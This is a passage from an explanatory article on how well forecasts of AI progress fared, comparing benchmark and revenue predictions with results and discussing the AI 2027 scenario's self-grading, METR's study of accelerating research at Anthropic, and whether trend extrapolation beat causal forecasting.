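| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
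| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents were mostly followers of the AI Digest, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They still underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew 4.8-fold. Some who guessed too low on Cybench had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in past scores. The median forecast for the software test was too high, partly because some respondents expected scores to quickly reach the maximum.

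The best-known detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That grade depends on the method of averaging. The original grade, 58% to 66%, came from averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power. The grade for time horizons is even less certain. Progress was at 104% of the pace in the scenario's underlying model, but only 66% of the pace in the published chart, which contained an error.

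By November 2026 the scenario, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year, looked more plausible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and found that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures aren't directly comparable because METR's covers all causes of faster improvement, not just AI. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but calls that share very uncertain.

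In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the scenario. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR's finding also counts against the forum post's prediction that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up more of computing budgets. At Anthropic, at least, the already fast pace of progress roughly doubled. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

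METR's evidence has serious gaps. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The 1.9 figure comes from an index of tasks that are easy to check, and it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

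Data from real work, however, suggest slower improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looks at the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. This record is also short, covering four months at one company. The two findings can both be right, because Naam's data cover messy everyday research, while METR's index covers tasks with clear answers.

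### Did trends or causes predict better?

So far, extending the trend has worked better than predicting that a particular cause would slow it down. The forum post gave a plausible reason for a slowdown but was wrong about 2026, at least for well-defined tasks. Greenblatt's expectation was also too low. The extrapolations were too low as well, but they didn't wrongly predict a slowdown.

The comparison is less clear than it seems because forecasters had more than one trend to extend. A forecast that assumed a doubling every seven months was much too slow, while one that assumed the faster pace since 2024 came closer. The spread of reinforcement learning was one good reason to choose the faster pace, and that reason is a causal one. *AI 2027* also relied on a causal argument, that AI would contribute to its own development. Its forecast looked too optimistic in early 2026 but rather good by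 November.

Forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months, partly because of METR's new set of tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group has since added revenue and AI's measured effect on research speed to its evidence, so its forecast depends less on one chart.

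These results are much weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because nearly all the forecasts cover the same two years and a single surprise, such as better training methods, can make every cautious one wrong at once. Even if three contests were independent, a method no better than its rival would have a one-in-eight chance of winning all of them. Older technologies provide a longer record, but their production usually grew steadily, so that record rarely shows what happens when a cause of improvement weakens.

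The forecasts about limits on money and computing haven't had a real test yet. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, modelled a slowdown in computing growth but considered it unclear whether one would happen by 2030. None of the graded forecasts was about the price of a fixed level of AI, so a company choosing between a 1,000-fold, a 59-fold and a 7-fold fall in price has no comparable record to consult.
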